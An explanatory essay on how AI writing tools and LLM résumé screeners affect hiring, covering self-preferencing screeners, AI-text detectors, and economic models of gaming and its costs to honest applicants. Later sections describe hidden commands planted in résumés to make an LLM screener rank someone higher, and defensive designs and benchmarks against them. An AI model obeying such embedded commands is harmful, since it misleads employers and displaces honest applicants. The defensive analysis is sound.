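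Workers were more likely to get a job offer when they spent longer editing. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, when the average for these applications was only 0.44%. The researchers compared each worker's applications with one another, so this isn't just because better workers edit more. People may still take more care over jobs that suit them. In that case, editing would help show employers which applicants suit the job, as writing the whole letter used to.

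If the logistics company asks for a sample of the planner's own writing, submitting an LLM's work is manipulation even if every fact in the sample is true, because it deceives the company about who wrote it. But if the company's employees use an LLM every day to write to clients, a sample written without one may be a poor test of the job.

### Screeners that favour AI prose

The recruiters in these studies were human, but LLM screeners can favour their own model's prose. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, measured this using 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became widespread. The researchers had several LLMs write their own versions, then had each LLM judge its version against the original.

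After the researchers controlled for quality, the major models' bias towards their own versions ranged from 67% to 82%. (Zero appears to mean no preference, since the paper counts 28% as favouritism in another comparison.) In the researchers' simulations of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants who used the same LLM as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

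These figures don't show how much an applicant gains by picking the *right* LLM, because the comparison is with people who used none. When the LLMs chose between their own version and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own to Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. Much of the 23% to 60% might therefore come from using any good LLM.

The models in that study are now dated. A newer test, by Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 LLMs write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the LLMs then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Using the screener's own model helped much less than the older study might suggest:

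| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker candidates, judged on their CVs alone | 2.25 points |
| The most favoured writing model and the average one, judged on letters alone | 0.45 points |
| The most favoured writing model and the average one, judged on letters and CVs | 0.12 points |
| The strongest preference of any model for its own letters, judged with CVs | 0.22 points |
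| Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for its own letters, judged with CVs | None |

Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. In the worst combination, all 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and all 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 more of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25 than if everyone had used the same model, roughly doubling the number displaced by noise in the scores alone. Real applicants don't divide so neatly, so the usual effect should be smaller.

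Pagan and colleagues seem to overstate the risk that people who can't pay for AI will be stuck with models like Llama-3.1-8B, since companies offer free versions of their chatbots, like the one the Dutch students used. A more serious problem is that the study included no letters written by people, so it can't show whether newer screeners still undervalue human prose, which was the larger bias in the older study.

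The researchers also found that the screeners responded almost entirely to measurable features of the text. The most important by far was how closely the letter's content matched the job advertisement, followed by how easy the letter was to read. Once the researchers accounted for such features, knowing which model had written a letter barely helped explain the screeners' responses. An applicant could therefore get most of the benefit without AI by writing clearly and sticking to the advertised requirements.

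### Is it gaming to choose the screener's own model?

Suppose the planner learns which LLM the logistics company uses for screening, and has that LLM rewrite the résumé for this reason alone. The facts stay the same, and a human reader would find the new version no clearer. If the score rises, this is gaming, because the company has learned nothing new about the planner.

Fixing a badly parsed layout clarifies an application because it lets the screening software read a real job it had missed. Rewriting the application in the style the software scores highly isn't clarification, since it would raise an unqualified applicant's score in the same way as a qualified one's. There is still a good reason not to blame the planner. A fair judge wouldn't care which model polished the prose, so the flaw may be in the screener, and the planner may only be avoiding an unfair penalty.

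It still isn't manipulation. The recruiter sees the same true résumé as the software, and the planner has no reason to hide how they wrote it and hasn't told the screener what to conclude. The closest comparison is adding the word "outstanding" because some LLMs reward it, which is also gaming that the recruiter can see.

Another applicant might use the same LLM simply because it came with their phone, and would get the same advantage without adapting to the screener. An employer that tried to punish people for using the favoured model would mostly punish applicants for luck, and would be much better off fixing the screener. Xu, Li and Jiang tested two fixes. One was to tell the model to ignore who or what wrote a résumé and judge only its content. The other was to combine its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own output. These measures reduced the bias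 against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. Another proposal is to have the employer's own LLM rewrite every résumé before scoring it.

An employer could also choose a less biased screener, but it would have to test the exact set-up it plans to use. Pagan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine screeners when given only cover letters, and the least biased when given CVs as well.

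### Can recruiters or software recognise AI prose?

Recruiters seem to be poor at telling whether an application was written with AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed letters from their first experiment to 401 recruiters and told some of them that ChatGPT had helped with an unspecified number of the letters. The recruiters who were told this correctly identified whether a letter had involved ChatGPT 49% of the time, no better than chance. The more confident ones were no more accurate. The experiment used only 12 letters, but the result is a bad sign for any employer that relies on its staff to notice AI use.

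Employers on Freelancer.com discounted letters written with the site's tool more heavily than others, which hints that they can sometimes tell when a letter was written with AI. Another explanation is that when one tool writes thousands of letters, the remaining differences between them may be too weak a guide to the workers for employers to respond to.

Automatic detectors earned their bad reputation early. In a well-known 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time flagged predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of common words.

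The best detectors have improved greatly since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago, found that three commercial detectors did much better than an older free one. The best of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Neither the 2023 result nor the 2025 one applies to all detectors, so an employer needs to know how its own detector performs on applications, on text from recent models, and on people writing in a second language.

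Even a very accurate detector can have trouble with text that is part human and part AI, as many applications probably are. If the planner writes a draft, has an LLM fix the grammar, and then changes half the sentences back, the question "Did AI write this?" has no correct yes-or-no answer.

### When most applicants use AI

Hidden text is rare, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations. AI writing is common, which reverses the arithmetic. The recruiters in the Dutch study believed that 61% of applicants used LLMs. Suppose the true figure for the logistics job is 70%, and that the company's detector catches 90% of AI-written applications and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With 1,000 applicants, it would produce these results:

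| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Did not use AI | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 645 | 355 | 1,000 |

The detector's precision is about 98%, since 630 of its 645 flags are right. That is higher than the hidden-text detector's precision on real résumés. But this detector wrongly flags one in 20 people who wrote their own applications, while the hidden-text detector wrongly flagged about one in 550 honest applicants. Precision is high here mainly because so few people in this pool wrote without AI.

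The errors may also be concentrated among non-native English speakers. Suppose they make up 60 of the 300 unaided writers, and the company has bought a detector as bad as the average one in 2023. It would flag about 37 of the 60. If the company rejects them, it loses people who wrote without AI, as it wanted. Rejecting everyone who did use AI could also hurt the company, since Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped employers judge applicants from non-English-speaking countries more accurately.

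The larger problem is that using AI usually isn't wrong. Suppose one in ten AI users let the LLM invent or exaggerate something, and the detector catches them at the same rate as other AI users. Then only 63 of the 645 flagged applicants, about 10%, have done something the company should worry about. A perfect detector would do no better, because it would flag all 700 AI users, and only 70 of them, again 10%, would have invented or exaggerated anything. The rest would include people who had only corrected their spelling.

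If the company rejects everyone the detector flags, it will lose about two-thirds of its applicants, and a fifth of those who remain will still have used AI. Invented claims in applications written without AI would also get through, so the company would have to check applicants' claims to find the invented ones.

Detectors also give applicants something new to adapt to. Software often called a "humanizer" rewrites AI text to get past detectors. People who write their own applications have a similar incentive, because a recruiter or a detector might mistake careful prose for an LLM's. They may cut a precise word or leave in a clumsy sentence to seem more human. This is strategic adaptation by people who have no AI use to conceal, and it makes their applications worse.

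### Rules about using AI

The ISE's survey of graduate recruiters showed that employers disagree about whether applicants may use AI, and that many don't tell applicants either way. Freelancer.com encourages its use by providing an AI writing tool, but employers can't see who has used it.

A clear rule on AI use helps because the same use can be harmless in an application for one job and deceptive in an application for another. But if the employer can't detect violations, a ban mostly puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, so a ban is easier to defend for a short, supervised writing exercise than for a résumé written at home.

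Asking applicants to disclose their use of AI seems like a reasonable compromise, and 49% of the recruiters in the Dutch study's second experiment favoured it. In that experiment, recruiters who knew exactly which letters involved ChatGPT didn't mark them down. But they were more generous to good letters that they knew were written without it, and more willing to interview those applicants. The evidence for this preference comes from just two strong letters of each kind. Recruiters preferred the unaided pair even when they didn't know who had used ChatGPT, so those letters may simply have been better.

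If the pattern is real, applicants asked to disclose AI use would have a reason to deny it, and those who admitted it would be at a disadvantage to those who lied. The researchers could tell recruiters the truth about each letter, but an employer would have to take the applicant's word. A general question such as "Did you use AI?" also doesn't distinguish correcting spelling from inventing a career. The employer would learn more by telling applicants that they may use an LLM to write up their experience but must be able to explain every claim, and then asking about some of those claims at interview.

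The employer must still decide whom to interview, and a polished letter now helps less with that decision. Employers on Freelancer.com responded by giving more weight to past work. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) analyses when it is still worth asking for application materials such as letters. Relying on past work would suit the planner, who has six years of it, but would disadvantage an equally capable school-leaver who has no record.

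## Who pays when a defense penalizes honest and dishonest applicants alike?

If the logistics company stops trusting polished letters and relies on past work instead, the hospital planner benefits and equally capable school-leavers lose out. Many defenses against gaming have this kind of side effect. They make the screener harder to fool without establishing whether a particular applicant has done anything wrong. The company could choose any of four:

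| Defense | What the company might do | Honest applicants who lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cutoff | Demand a score of 10 for a job that needs a 6 | Qualified people who find it hard to raise their scores |
| Less weight on anything applicants can alter | Ignore letters and rank people by degrees and experience | Good candidates with thin records |
| Secrecy | Refuse to say what the screener rewards | People who know nobody to ask |
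| Automatic rejection on suspicion | Reject every application that a detector flags | People whose honest files or prose look suspicious |

### Raising the cutoff

In the earlier worked example, the job needed a quality of 6 and each extra point on the score cost an applicant a quarter of what the job was worth to them. A cutoff of 10 kept out everyone unqualified, but most qualified people had to pay to reach it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, propose a way to measure this. An applicant's burden is the least they would have to spend to get in. The *social burden* of a rule is the average burden among qualified people:

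social burden of *f* = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x′*) | *y* = 1 ]

Here *x* is what the applicant starts with, *x′* is any altered version that rule *f* accepts, *c* is the cost of changing *x* to *x′*, and *y* = 1 means the applicant is qualified.

Suppose qualified applicants are spread evenly over scores of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. At a cutoff of 10, their burdens are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 times the job's value, so the social burden, which is the average, is 0.5. For a second group with the same qualifications but double the burden at each score, perhaps because they have less free time or can't afford help, the social burden is 1.0. Milli and colleagues call the difference between two groups' social burdens the *social gap*, which is 0.5 here.

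The 6s and 7s with doubled costs give up because they would have to spend more than the job is worth. The measure still counts what they would have needed to spend. Counting only actual spending would misleadingly make people with doubled costs look better off, since they spend an average of 0.3 of the job's value, compared with 0.5 for the others. Their average is lower because two-fifths of them have dropped out.

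The next table adds other cutoffs. The last two columns show the employer's mistakes, judged by the quality people started with.

| Cutoff | Burden, ordinary costs | Burden, doubled costs | Social gap | Mistakes, ordinary costs | Mistakes, doubled costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accepts 2s to 5s | Accepts 4s and 5s |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Accepts 4s and 5s | None |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Accepts 5s | Rejects 6s |
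| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | None | Rejects 6s and 7s |

Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the cutoff an employer would choose if nobody adapted also imposes a higher social burden. If two groups are equally qualified but one group's costs are κ times the other's, the social gap is (κ − 1) times the burden on the group with lower costs, so the gap never shrinks as the cutoff rises.

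A gap also appears when everyone has the same costs but one group's scores start too low. The paper's example is grammatical errors on a job application. Errors may suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful non-native speaker may make them too, and a screener that treats everyone's errors alike will underrate that person. If the screener scores all the non-native speakers in my example one point too low, the social gap is 0.05 at a cutoff of 6 and 0.25 at a cutoff of 10.

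The researchers looked for this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and raising the cutoff widened the social gap at every cost of improving a score that they tried. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed the costs. The study is therefore decent evidence of the effect's direction in lending, but weak evidence of its size anywhere.

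An employer may still be justified in raising its cutoff. Milli and colleagues think the right choice usually lies between ignoring adaptation and doing everything possible to defeat it. They suggest raising the cutoff gradually, as applicants learn how the rule works, and dropping requirements that are burdensome for applicants but add little accuracy. They also assume that adaptation never makes anyone better qualified, and accept that a heavy burden might be worthwhile if it did.

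Some employers may be making interviews harder without making them more relevant to the job. In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), Indian engineering students describe interviews that were "a lot harder than what the actual job might be", full of programming puzzles they didn't expect to use at work. These are students' impressions, but if they are right, employers who made interviews harder because they distrusted grades also gave students another reason to have AI coach them for the interviews.

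### Why help for disadvantaged applicants can backfire

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) explain why an employer can't simply find a cutoff that is fair to both groups. They use "manipulation" to mean any costly change to what the employer sees, and their main example is paying for exam coaching. In their model, the employer knows exactly what adaptation costs each group but has to apply one rule to everybody, because it can rarely set separate standards openly.

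In my example, the perfect cutoff is 10 for people with ordinary costs and 8 for people with doubled costs. At 9, the employer accepts some unqualified people with ordinary costs and rejects some qualified people with doubled costs. Hu and colleagues prove that any cutoff a sensible employer picks produces one or both of these errors, but never errors that favour the group with higher costs.

If the two groups are the same size and applicants are spread evenly, cutoffs of 8, 9 and 10 all produce the same number of mistakes, so an employer that only counts mistakes has no reason to prefer any of them. An employer that worries more about bad hires than about missing good people will choose 10, and the qualified people it rejects as a result will be those with doubled costs.

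Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing those people's efforts to adapt, for example with free résumé coaching, can leave some applicants worse off and none better off, while the employer gains.

My example can show how. Suppose the company most wants to avoid rejecting qualified people, so it sets the cutoff at 8. It then pays half the costs of the disadvantaged group, which brings them down to the ordinary level. Now a cutoff of 10 makes no mistakes in either group, so the company raises it. This is what happens to the qualified people it meant to help:

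| Quality | Spending before the subsidy (cutoff 8) | Spending after the subsidy (cutoff 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody in the subsidised group gains. In the other group, the 4s and 5s lose jobs they weren't qualified for, and the 6s to 9s have to spend more. Hu and colleagues add that in many such cases everyone, including the employer, would have preferred that nobody could alter their features.

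The harm comes from raising the cutoff after the subsidy. If the cutoff had been 10 both before and after the subsidy, the subsidy would have let in the 6s and 7s and halved the costs of the 8s and 9s. So coaching can help disadvantaged applicants, as long as the employer doesn't respond to better applications by raising the cutoff.

### Ignoring whatever applicants can alter

Instead of demanding higher scores, an employer could ignore the parts of an application that are easiest to polish. Qian and Yu ask when this makes sense. In their model, the employer sees credentials and work history, which applicants can't change, and "reports", such as cover letters and take-home assignments, which they can inflate. They call the skill of inflating reports easily "manipulation ability", but I'll call it polishing skill because it needn't involve deception.

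Whether AI improves everyone's polishing skill equally matters a great deal. In one hypothetical example, candidates have identical credentials, their true ability is either 6 or 8, and the report scale has no upper limit. Each candidate will inflate a report only as far as the job makes worthwhile, and how far that is depends on their polishing skill.

| How far candidates will inflate a report | Score the employer requires | 8s who reach it | 6s who reach it |
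|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 points | 10.5 | All | None |
| 13 to 14 points | 20.5 | All | None |
| 0 to 20 points, evenly spread | 18 | 50% | 40% |
| 0 to 200 points, evenly spread | 108 | 50% | 49% |

If AI lets every applicant add ten more points to their score, the employer can raise the requirement by ten and lose nothing. But if it helps some applicants far more than others, those who pass are mostly the people who are good at polishing their reports. Qian and Yu prove that as the spread in polishing skill keeps growing, the advantage of using reports over ranking people by credentials alone shrinks towards zero under any rule. They call this "strategic feature collapse". People whose ability doesn't show in their credentials lose out.

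Qian and Yu propose a *dual-track* rule to let some of those people in. Applicants with strong credentials get in without having to submit a report, and some of those who would otherwise miss out can qualify with a report that meets a very high standard. In the third row of the table, the employer could require a score of 27. Candidates with an ability of 6 can score at most 26, but the most skilled polishers among those with an ability of 8 can reach 27. To make room for them, the employer stops accepting the weakest of the applicants who used to get in on credentials.

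Only 5% of the 8s could reach 27. The other 95% would miss out because they are good at the job but not exceptional at polishing. If the spread were 0 to 200 points, an equally safe requirement would admit only 0.5% of the 8s. Those who succeed also have to give up nearly everything the job is worth to them.

Qian and Yu show that when polishing skill varies widely, and under some further conditions, the dual-track rule captures almost all the benefit that reports can still provide. But that benefit can be tiny. In one of their examples, hiring on credentials alone is worth 1.375, and making the best possible use of reports adds about 0.01 divided by the spread in polishing skill. The gain is even smaller if polishing skill has no upper limit.

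A bigger advantage for most applicants may be that people with strong credentials don't have to write anything. Qian and Yu construct a market in which an employer would hire exactly the same people with or without a report, yet producing the report can cancel out almost the full value of the job for each of them. The employer gains nothing from asking for the report, but it has no reason to stop because it doesn't bear the burden.

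### Is polishing skill really unrelated to ability?

The collapse result assumes that among people with the same credentials, polishing skill is unrelated to ability. Qian and Yu defend this with the example of surgeons, whose skill at improving a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. The assumption is much less plausible for marketing jobs, where presenting things well is part of the work. If people who polish better also make better employees, a polished letter is still a useful sign of ability.

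Weaker candidates could also be able to inflate their reports more than stronger ones. In the Dutch experiment on cover letters, ChatGPT improved the weakest letters most. If candidates with an ability of 6 can inflate a report by four points and those with an ability of 8 by only two, both reach 10 and an employer can't tell them apart by their reports. Reports can then become useless even if candidates differ little in polishing skill.

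The relationship probably also differs between groups, since in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments ChatGPT made applicants from non-English-speaking countries easier to judge. Qian and Yu acknowledge that AI may help weaker applicants most, but point out that the studies suggesting this don't directly test their own assumption, which is about people with the same credentials.

Before ignoring letters, an employer could check whether they predict performance among its recent hires with similar credentials. This test is imperfect because it leaves out everyone the employer rejected, but it is better than assuming that letters from surgeons and copywriters are equally uninformative.

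### Newcomers with little except a letter

Ashlagi, Johari and colleagues (2026) also predict that employers will fall back on experience. In their draft paper, *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?*, they assume that AI makes application materials less informative, whereas Qian and Yu derive this loss from how applicants respond to the hiring rule. 冷眸 (2026) summarises the draft in *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* ("Can the labour market still function in the age of AI?") on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

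In the model, each applicant is either experienced or not, and either suits the job or doesn't. The company sees their experience and some unreliable application materials, then decides whether to pay for a full evaluation. As the materials become less reliable, the company relies more on experience. This most hurts applicants who suit the job but have no experience, because the materials were their only chance to show that they suit it.

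To illustrate with my own numbers, suppose 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones are suitable for the job, and a full evaluation is worthwhile only if an applicant has at least a 40% chance of being suitable. An "80% reliable" letter is favorable for 80% of suitable applicants and unfavorable for 80% of unsuitable ones.

| Applicant | Chance of being suitable if letters are 80% reliable | Chance if letters are 55% reliable |
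|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, with a good letter | 50% | 23% |
| Experienced, with a poor letter | 27% | 55% |

When letters are reliable, the company evaluates the newcomer who wrote a good one and turns down the experienced applicant who wrote a poor one. When the spread of AI writing makes letters unreliable, the company turns down the newcomer and evaluates the experienced applicant, who benefits even without using AI.

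The company can also evaluate too few people from society's point of view, because it counts only its own gain from finding a good employee, not what the job is worth to the applicant. When the materials are very unreliable, it may evaluate only experienced applicants, or nobody. 冷眸 warns against reading these extreme results as predictions of real rejection rates, since they hold only under specific conditions. The article also raises the concern that if companies hire only people with experience, there could eventually be fewer entry-level jobs in which to get it.

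As a remedy, Ashlagi and colleagues propose a cheap assessment between the letter and the full evaluation. In my example, suppose inexperienced applicants with good letters take a short test that is 80% reliable. Those who pass have a 55% chance of being suitable, so the company evaluates them fully. If the full evaluation is always accurate, the test is worth using as long as it costs less than about an eighth as much as the full evaluation.

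Some evidence suggests that extra information helps most when a résumé has little in it. *Better Together* measured how well different kinds of information predicted which candidates would succeed, using AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding ratings from an AI interview raised AUC by 0.18 for junior candidates and by 0.08 for the rest. But assessments take applicants' time, and the AI interview in the study's trial put many of them off.

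### Keeping the criteria secret

Employers can make gaming harder by not telling applicants what the screener rewards. This secrecy doesn't protect against a hidden command to rank someone first, because an applicant can write one without knowing the criteria. Secrecy can also keep honest applicants from clarifying their experience. A planner who doesn't know that a logistics company uses a simple keyword filter may not realise that it will miss "rota planning".

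The case for secrecy is stronger for criteria that are useful but easy to fake. Even then, *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows, using a model of hiring, that secrecy can be the wrong choice for the employer. The company in the model judges applicants on two criteria. One, such as a good forecasting course, improves their work and is easier for able people to get. The other, such as a line about volunteering, is more common among able people but doesn't improve their work and takes almost no effort to fake. When the rule is secret, applicants know that the course counts but can't work out what the other criterion is.

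If the company publishes its rule, everyone mentions volunteering, so able applicants can no longer stand out that way and have to put more work into forecasting. If they have a large advantage in forecasting, less able applicants won't keep up, and the company can tell the two groups apart. If their advantage is small, both groups study harder and the company hires both. The company is still better off if the forecasting course makes people productive enough.

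In their model, Wang, Huang and colleagues find that in most cases where the company does better by publishing its rule, applicants do better if the rule stays secret, because secrecy lets able people get hired with less effort. Under some conditions, both sides gain from publication.

That result depends on nobody discovering the secret criterion. In a real labour market, some people usually can, especially those with the right contacts. Laufer and colleagues cite Lauren Rivera's research on elite firms, in which applicants from well-resourced backgrounds did better at every stage of hiring, helped by money, social connections and cultural knowledge. Milli and colleagues give the example of high-achieving US students from poor families. Many never apply to selective colleges, probably because they have less access to information about college, even though financial aid would often make those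 colleges cheaper for them.

People also share what they find out. Self-published romance authors used private chat groups to swap advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations, according to Milli and colleagues. A résumé-writing service could similarly compare results across hundreds of clients, which an individual applicant can't do.

A secret cutoff can be especially unfair when it leaks to only some applicants. Suppose the cutoff is 8, but most people believe it is 6. Applicants of quality 7 submit their honest scores and get rejected, while someone of quality 4 who has heard the real cutoff can raise their score by four points and get in. If the company had published the cutoff, the applicants of quality 7 could have raised their scores by one point and got in, spending a quarter of the job's value. If it had kept the cutoff fully secret, they would still have been rejected, but the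 applicant of quality 4 wouldn't have got in ahead of them.

### Rejecting anyone who looks suspicious

Automatic rejection hurts honest applicants whenever a detector wrongly flags them. The risk of this was small with the hidden-text detector that the hireEZ researchers used, but very high for non-native speakers with the AI-writing detectors of 2023.

Recruiters can act on suspicion without a detector. *AI-Written Applications Are Now the #2 Red Flag in Hiring* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools. Nearly half said they treated heavily AI-generated materials as a red flag. A red flag doesn't always mean rejection, but recruiters in the Dutch study couldn't reliably recognise AI writing, so some of these managers probably hold suspected AI use against applicants who wrote every word themselves.

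There may be a similar penalty in university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025, and found that AI-written essays were common and were penalized. This doesn't show that admissions staff suspected AI, because they may have just found the essays dull.

Non-native speakers can be penalized whether or not they use an LLM. If they leave grammatical errors in an application, a screener may take the errors for carelessness. If they use an LLM to fix them, a detector or a suspicious recruiter may reject them for using AI. Even if they fix the errors themselves, a poor detector may misclassify their writing as an LLM's because the vocabulary is plain. An employer could avoid the first problem by ignoring grammar when hiring for jobs that don't require good writing,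 which would also give applicants less need to use an LLM.

Disabled applicants may face a similar problem with ordinary aids. A detector that compares the page with the extracted text could report image descriptions for blind readers as hidden text. Someone with dyslexia might use an LLM to turn rough notes into paragraphs, and someone who can't type for long might do the same with dictated text. An employer that automatically rejects AI-written prose would reject both.

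It is unclear how often this happens. The hireEZ study compared flag rates by region and education, which can't show whether disabled applicants face more false alarms. To find out, someone would need to run detectors on many honest résumés made with assistive software, check the flags by hand, and learn what employers did about them. The evidence on language is better, but the most worrying results concern old detectors and exam essays rather than current detectors and job applications.

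An honest explanation could clear up many of these cases, but automatic rejection gives applicants no chance to offer one. They may never learn that a detector flagged their file. Even if they do, explaining the flag might mean telling the employer about a disability before an interview.

The same screening mistake can also affect an applicant at more than one employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers that all used one vendor's screening algorithms. Significantly more people were rejected everywhere they applied than if each decision had been independent. Those totals mean that at most about a fifth of the applicants can have applied more than once, so these people were a minority.

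Bommasani and colleagues studied ordinary screening rather than manipulation flags, but the problem could easily be worse for flags. If an applicant sends the same file to ten employers that use the same detector, a false alarm at one is likely to recur at the other nine. Someone whose template contains stray text could apply for months and conclude that they aren't qualified.

### Doing nothing also hurts honest applicants

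An employer could reply that honest applicants suffer if it does nothing. This is a serious point that social burden doesn't capture. At a cutoff of 6, the social burden in my example is zero because every qualified person gets in without spending anything, but the rule also accepts many unqualified people. Milli and colleagues' model doesn't limit how many people the employer can accept, while a real company with ten interview slots has to turn a qualified person away whenever an unqualified one takes a slot.

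The research on AI-written letters supports the employer here. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the most able workers lost jobs to less able ones once written proposals stopped carrying information. Abbas Nejad and colleagues, who ran the Dutch experiment, also modeled the job market. *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, an item in SUFE's university newsletter, reports that less skilled candidates in that model more often end up in jobs that are too demanding for them and displace stronger candidates. Both results come from models, but the mechanism is plausible.

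These findings give employers a good reason to change how they assess people, but they don't justify every defense. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that AI could make candidates impossible to tell apart if employers leave their tests unchanged, particularly tests of routine work that AI can do. It recommends redesigning the tests and continuing to judge people on performance. Employers who fell back on credentials would give up on finding able people who don't have them.

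Against rare tricks such as hidden text, even a crude defense can help honest applicants as a group. Suppose 100 people apply for a job with ten interview slots, and one gets a slot by using a hidden command. The 99 honest applicants compete for the other nine. If the company uses a detector that rejects the cheat and also 5% of the honest applicants, about five people, the remaining 94 compete for all ten slots, so honest applicants get one more interview in total.

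If the detector's mistakes were random, every honest applicant could reasonably welcome it, because their average chance of an interview would rise from 9.1% to 10.1%. It would wrongly flag a different five of them each time. But a detector that reacts to a template, a second language or an assistive aid will tend to flag the same people every time they apply. Those five would miss out on every interview so that the other 94 could have a slightly better chance. The company would have little reason to notice, since it would still fill all ten slots with honest candidates.

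## Which defenses stop manipulation without punishing ordinary adaptation?

The detector that wrongly flagged five honest applicants did so much harm because the company rejected everyone it flagged. If the company had deleted the text that a recruiter couldn't see and scored the remaining text, the cheat would have lost the unfair advantage and the five honest applicants would still have been considered. Most of the defenses below also don't require accusing anyone.

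| Defense | What it acts on | What it can stop | What an honest applicant risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only the visible page | The file | Hidden skills and hidden commands | Losing words that the software wrongly treats as hidden |
| Separating the résumé from the instructions | The model's input | Commands, hidden or visible | Very little |
| Scoring the employer's own rewrite as well | The prose | Unequal access to good writing software | A rewrite that invents facts |
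| Work samples | The test | Claims to skills the applicant lacks | Time |
| Checking claims | The applicant's statements | Invented experience | A record that is missing or wrong |

### Scoring what a recruiter would see

A screener can be set to read only the text a person would see on the page. Of the planner's eight options, this would defeat the hidden list of skills and the hidden text addressed to the screener. It wouldn't affect the forecasting course, the simpler layout, the use of the posting's terms or the LLM rewrite, because their results are visible. The planner could still get credit for the hidden skills by listing them openly.

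The employer can treat every file this way, so it doesn't have to decide who meant to cheat. The false alarms in the hireEZ study usually came from harmless fragments such as decorative text. Deleting such fragments does an applicant little or no harm, while rejection takes away any chance of the job. An employer therefore needs strong evidence to reject someone but very little to ignore a fragment.

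Deleting hidden text can still remove a real qualification. One of the hireEZ detectors sometimes reported visible text as hidden, so the software might delete "SQL" from a page where everyone can see it. The employer could keep any words it isn't sure are hidden, or show applicants the extracted text and let them correct it. It should also make an exception for any keyword field it asked applicants to fill in.

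Some applicants will probably keep hiding text if a failed attempt carries no penalty, but they would have little to gain. In Baxi and colleagues' tests, a command moved one of ten equal candidates up about four places with the more susceptible model. If the employer's software removed 95% of hidden commands, the average gain would fall to about a fifth of a place.

### Keeping the résumé separate from the instructions

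A visible command would survive this cleaning. A carelessly built screener adds the résumé directly after the employer's instructions, so the LLM receives both as one continuous text. A better design puts the résumé in a clearly marked block and tells the model to assess the block's contents without following any instructions in it.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared this separation with filters that remove hidden or suspicious text. The benchmark has 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contain a command. An attack counts as successful only if the résumé gets a better result than the same résumé without the command.

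| Defense | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All the filters, without separation | 16.7% |
| Separation, without filters | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The zeros don't show how well separation works with a real LLM. The screener in this test was a simple program that Barach had written to obey commands among the instructions and ignore those in the marked block, so separation was almost guaranteed to succeed. Barach acknowledges this and expects a commercial LLM to respect the boundary only partly. The results do show that filters can miss reworded commands.

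The benchmark also tests only commands, which made up about 7% of the hidden text in the hireEZ study. Most of the rest was qualifications, which an LLM is supposed to take into account, so separation has no effect on them. For real résumés, scoring only the visible page may therefore matter more than separation, which is the reverse of Barach's ranking. An employer can easily do both. Barach's whole defense took less than half a millisecond per document, but those documents were short, and the software can't yet determine what a reader would see in a PDF or Word file.

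ResumeShield's detector found 68 of the 72 commands and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean documents. With so few clean documents, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%, far above the hireEZ detector's rate.

The four commands it missed were all reworded and visible. Barach argues that hiding a command makes it easier for software to detect, while leaving it visible lets a person read it. Managers mostly open high-scoring applications, so a visible command that works is likely to get noticed. This protection disappears if nobody reads the résumé before the interview invitations go out.

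### Giving everyone the same writing help

Some applicants also gain an advantage by polishing their résumés with a better LLM. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh et al., 2025) proposes that the employer give everyone similar help. The employer's own LLM rewrites each résumé, the screener scores both versions, and the higher score counts. The employer doesn't need to know who used AI.

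Suppose two equally qualified planners have written résumés that fall below the cutoff. One has a strong LLM whose rewrite would pass 60% of the time, and the other has a weak LLM whose rewrite would pass 20% of the time. A rewrite by the employer's LLM would pass 50% of the time.

| | Chance of passing with one ticket | Chance with two |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the strong LLM | 60% | 80% |
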